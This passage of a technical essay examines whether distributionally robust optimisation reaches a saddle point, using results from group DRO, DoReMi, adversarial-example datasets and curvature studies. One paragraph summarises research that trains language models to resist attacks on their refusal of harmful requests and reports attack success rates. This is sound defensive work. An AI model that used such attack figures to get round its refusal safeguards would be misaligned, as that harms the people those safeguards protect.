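| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

DRO beats equal weights by about two standard deviations of the difference on Waterbirds, one and a half on CelebA and six on MultiNLI. Only the MultiNLI lead is clearly too large to be due to chance in the test sample. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal weights overemphasised MultiNLI's rare group at the expense of the others.

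The MultiNLI result does not show that the saddle-point condition fails, because equal weights are not the adversary's weights. In the logistic regression with one intercept, equal weights did not produce the robust model even though a saddle point existed. A tie would not confirm the condition either, because in the three-group network with one hidden unit, a fixed weighting produced a robust model although the game has no saddle point.

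A later experiment, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), illustrates this objection. It trains a network's features on one part of the data, then freezes them and retrains only the last layer on another part. With frozen features and cross-entropy, the last layer is a logistic regression with one or more outputs, so the loss is convex in the parameters being trained. The paper compares three ways of retraining this layer, again by worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

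| Dataset | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.1 | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 85.0 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 56.4 | 59.3 | 69.1 |

When only the last layer is trained on MultiNLI, group DRO beats reweighting by 11 points, close to its 12.9-point lead over equal weights when the whole network is trained. The loss is convex in the last layer's parameters, which guarantees a saddle point as long as a robust solution exists. A duality gap therefore cannot explain why standard weights do worse there. The cause must be poorly chosen weights, several models sharing the same minimum, or the difference between training loss and test accuracy. The same causes could explain the result for whole networks.

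Freezing the features would also be a good first stage for the direct test, because a convex solver can then find the best last layer under $\hat q$ exactly. If changing only the last layer noticeably lowers the weighted loss, $\hat\theta$ does not minimise that loss, and there is no need to retrain the rest of the network.

Other work has found simple balancing much more competitive. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2021 that giving groups equal weight, or discarding examples until the groups are the same size, came close to the best specialised methods on several standard benchmarks, although group DRO kept a clear lead on MultiNLI. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes a 2022 method that retrains the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group and obtains results similar to group DRO. Balancing should do well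 if the saddle-point condition holds and the least favourable weights are nearly equal, but it may also find a network with good worst-group accuracy when the condition fails. Its success is a practical reason to try fixed weights first, but it does not show whether the condition holds.

The condition concerns the loss, and accuracy can also fall when the loss improves. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies DRO to a task in which a language model assigns codes and sub-codes to text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard DRO lowered the average group loss but also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. The paper's own reweighting method improved both scores by 1.13 points and had the lowest average group loss. From the F1 scores alone, standard DRO would have seemed not to reduce the loss.

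### Adversaries without predefined groups

In other experiments, the adversary weights individual examples without group labels. Michel and colleagues' 2022 method uses a second network to set the weights. The table compares its worst-group test accuracy with that of DRO over a Kullback-Leibler ball and that of group DRO, which uses group labels during training.

| Dataset | ERM | Kullback-Leibler ball | Learned weights | Group DRO |
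|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with "so" | 2.2 | 28.1 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| Toxicity in tweets | 19.6 | 17.5 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 89.2 |

The learned weights seem to pick out meaningful groups more often than the losses do. In the film-review data, an under-represented group with a high error rate made up 26 per cent of the tenth of validation examples that the learned adversary weighted most, but only 9 per cent of the tenth with the highest losses. This suggests that the final adversary's weights could be used to construct a training set, but Michel and colleagues did not retrain a model on them.

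*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) uses the exponential weights of Kullback-Leibler DRO to improve average accuracy. At every step, the method gives an example with loss $u$ a weight of $e^{\gamma\min(u,c)}$, where the cap $c$ limits the influence of mislabelled examples. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 78.44 per cent with ordinary training to 79.11 per cent. Two existing algorithms for Kullback-Leibler DRO did no better than ordinary training, reaching 78.03 and 77.12 per cent.

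The cap matters more when labels are wrong. With 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, ordinary training reached 70.8 per cent accuracy and training with the cap reached 88.9 per cent. An uncapped method averaged 73.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. The gains therefore depend on preventing the adversary from playing its best response. Retraining with the final capped weights fixed would show whether a fixed weighting produces the same benefit, but it would not test the original DRO game.

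*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It builds on methods that train a model to refuse harmful requests while an attacker perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. It replaces the plain average of the losses with a Kullback-Leibler DRO objective. For one of these methods, the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, one variant reduced the success rate to zero, but the model's score on harmless queries fell to 65 per cent. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the success rates are rough.

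Reweighting changed the results so much that weights must affect such models, unlike in the linear theory of interpolation. But the experiment compares uniform weights with weights that change at every step, so it does not show whether a new run with the final weights held fixed throughout would produce an equally resistant model.

### Reusing the weights

DoReMi, a method that Xie, Pham and colleagues published in 2023, reuses an adversary's weights to choose how much of each kind of text, such as web pages, books or code, to include in a language model's training data. It first trains a small model with 280 million parameters in a group DRO game over these domains. The game measures loss relative to that of a reference model, so the reference losses act as calibration constants. The adversary's weights, averaged over the run, then set the proportions for training a model with 8 billion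 parameters. On a large public collection of text, this larger model took 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the default proportions.

Training the large model does not test the saddle-point condition, because changing the model's size changes the minimax game. A weighting that is least favourable for small models may be far from least favourable for large ones. The result shows that the weights are useful, but they could be useful without being part of a saddle point.

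Xie and colleagues also came closer to the direct test by training new models, the same size as the DRO models, on the data proportions that DRO had produced. The new models generally had lower losses than the DRO models, and the difference was larger at one billion parameters than at 280 million. The larger DRO model did worse even than a model trained on the default proportions.

If a retrained model has a lower loss than the DRO model on every domain, it also has a lower loss under any weights, so the DRO model cannot form a saddle point with any weights. But the retrained model is then also more robust than the DRO model, which suggests that the DRO run optimised poorly. Xie and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because one run multiplied losses by the weights and the other sampled domains in proportion to them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the duality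 gap.

Later work has mostly chosen data mixtures in other ways. RegMix (2024) uses no adversary. It trains many small models on random mixtures and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions. Aioli (2024) found that none of the existing methods it tested consistently beat equal sampling of the domains in average loss. This casts doubt on how much learned weights help on average, but average loss does not measure how well a least favourable mixture protects the worst domain, which is what it is supposed to do.

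*Enhancing Dense Retrievers' Robustness with Group-level Reweighting* (2023) examines the DRO weights given to groups of web data when training a system to find documents relevant to a query. Weights rose steadily throughout training for the 30 groups that ended with the highest weights, and fell steadily for the 30 that ended with the lowest. The paper interprets this as stability, and concludes from further training on selected data that the highly weighted groups are more informative.

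The steady rise is less reassuring as evidence of a saddle point. Under the exponential update of group DRO with small steps, a group's weight changes at a rate proportional to

$$q_g\Big(L_g(\theta)-\sum_h q_hL_h(\theta)\Big).$$

A weight grows only while its group's loss is above the weighted average. At a saddle point, all groups with positive weight have the same loss, so their weights stop changing. If the retrieval system follows this update, weights still rising at the end mean the run has not reached equilibrium. Selecting whole groups by rank also discards the exact proportions, which a direct test would have to preserve.

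### Ordinary training on robust images

In their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built a fixed dataset meant to make networks trained on it robust to altered inputs. They started with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the original. They gave each new image the original's label, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

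Under attacks that could move an image by a distance of at most 0.25, the new network classified about 50% of the test images correctly, compared with about 80% for the adversarially trained network and less than 5% for an ordinary network trained on the original images. Training on a fixed dataset can therefore reproduce a substantial part of an adversarially trained network's robustness.

These images are not a worst-case distribution, however, because each began as an unrelated photograph and generally lies far outside the small region in which the adversary may move the original. The saddle-point condition concerns only distributions in the uncertainty set. The experiment is compatible with a perfect saddle point, since no one looked for a least favourable distribution, and with a large duality gap, since images outside the set can contain information that permitted images cannot. It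 does partly support the idea, which Słowik and Bottou discuss, that the right training images might make ordinary training robust.

A closer test would freeze the altered images at the end of adversarial training and train a new network on them, but interpolation complicates this test too. Suppose the robust network has a loss of 0.5 on its own worst altered images. A new network may memorise the one altered copy of each image and reach a loss near zero, while remaining vulnerable to other alterations. The frozen copies would then not be least favourable, but a random choice among many altered copies of each image might still be least favourable. The test therefore needs a sampler that keeps drawing new altered copies from a fixed distribution.

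### The argument from flat curvature

Słowik and Bottou expect large networks to avoid the negative curvature that makes fixed weights fail in the $\tanh$ example. They cite 2018 experiments by Sagun and colleagues, who measured the curvature of the loss while training large networks. The curvature was nearly zero in most directions and clearly positive in a few. Some directions always had negative curvature, but it was weak.

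These measurements cover only the parameter values that training visits, and gradient descent tends to leave regions of negative curvature. In the $\tanh$ example, training under equal weights ends at $\theta=2.76$, where the curvature is $+0.12$. Measuring only there would miss the curvature of $-0.62$ at the robust model.

Interpolation may account for part of the flatness. The negative part of a network's curvature comes from the term $\ell'(f_\theta)\,\nabla^2f_\theta$. The magnitude of $\ell'$ is 0.001 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, and 0.4 when the probability is 0.6, so the same $\nabla^2f_\theta$ contributes 400 times as much curvature in the second case. Strongly regularised DRO networks do not fit every example, so their loss may be less flat than that of networks that do.

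Weak negative curvature can also matter over a long distance. If the curvature along some direction stays at $-0.01$, moving a distance of 3 from a stationary point lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\times0.01\times9=0.045$.

Measuring the curvature at a DRO network under its own adversary weights would be more informative than measuring along ordinary training runs. Standard methods can estimate the most negative curvature of a large network without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. If this curvature is clearly negative, a step in that direction lowers the weighted loss, and the drop is a lower bound on the model-builder's gain. If it is close to zero, the network may be a local minimum under those weights, and only retraining from other starting points can reveal a better one.
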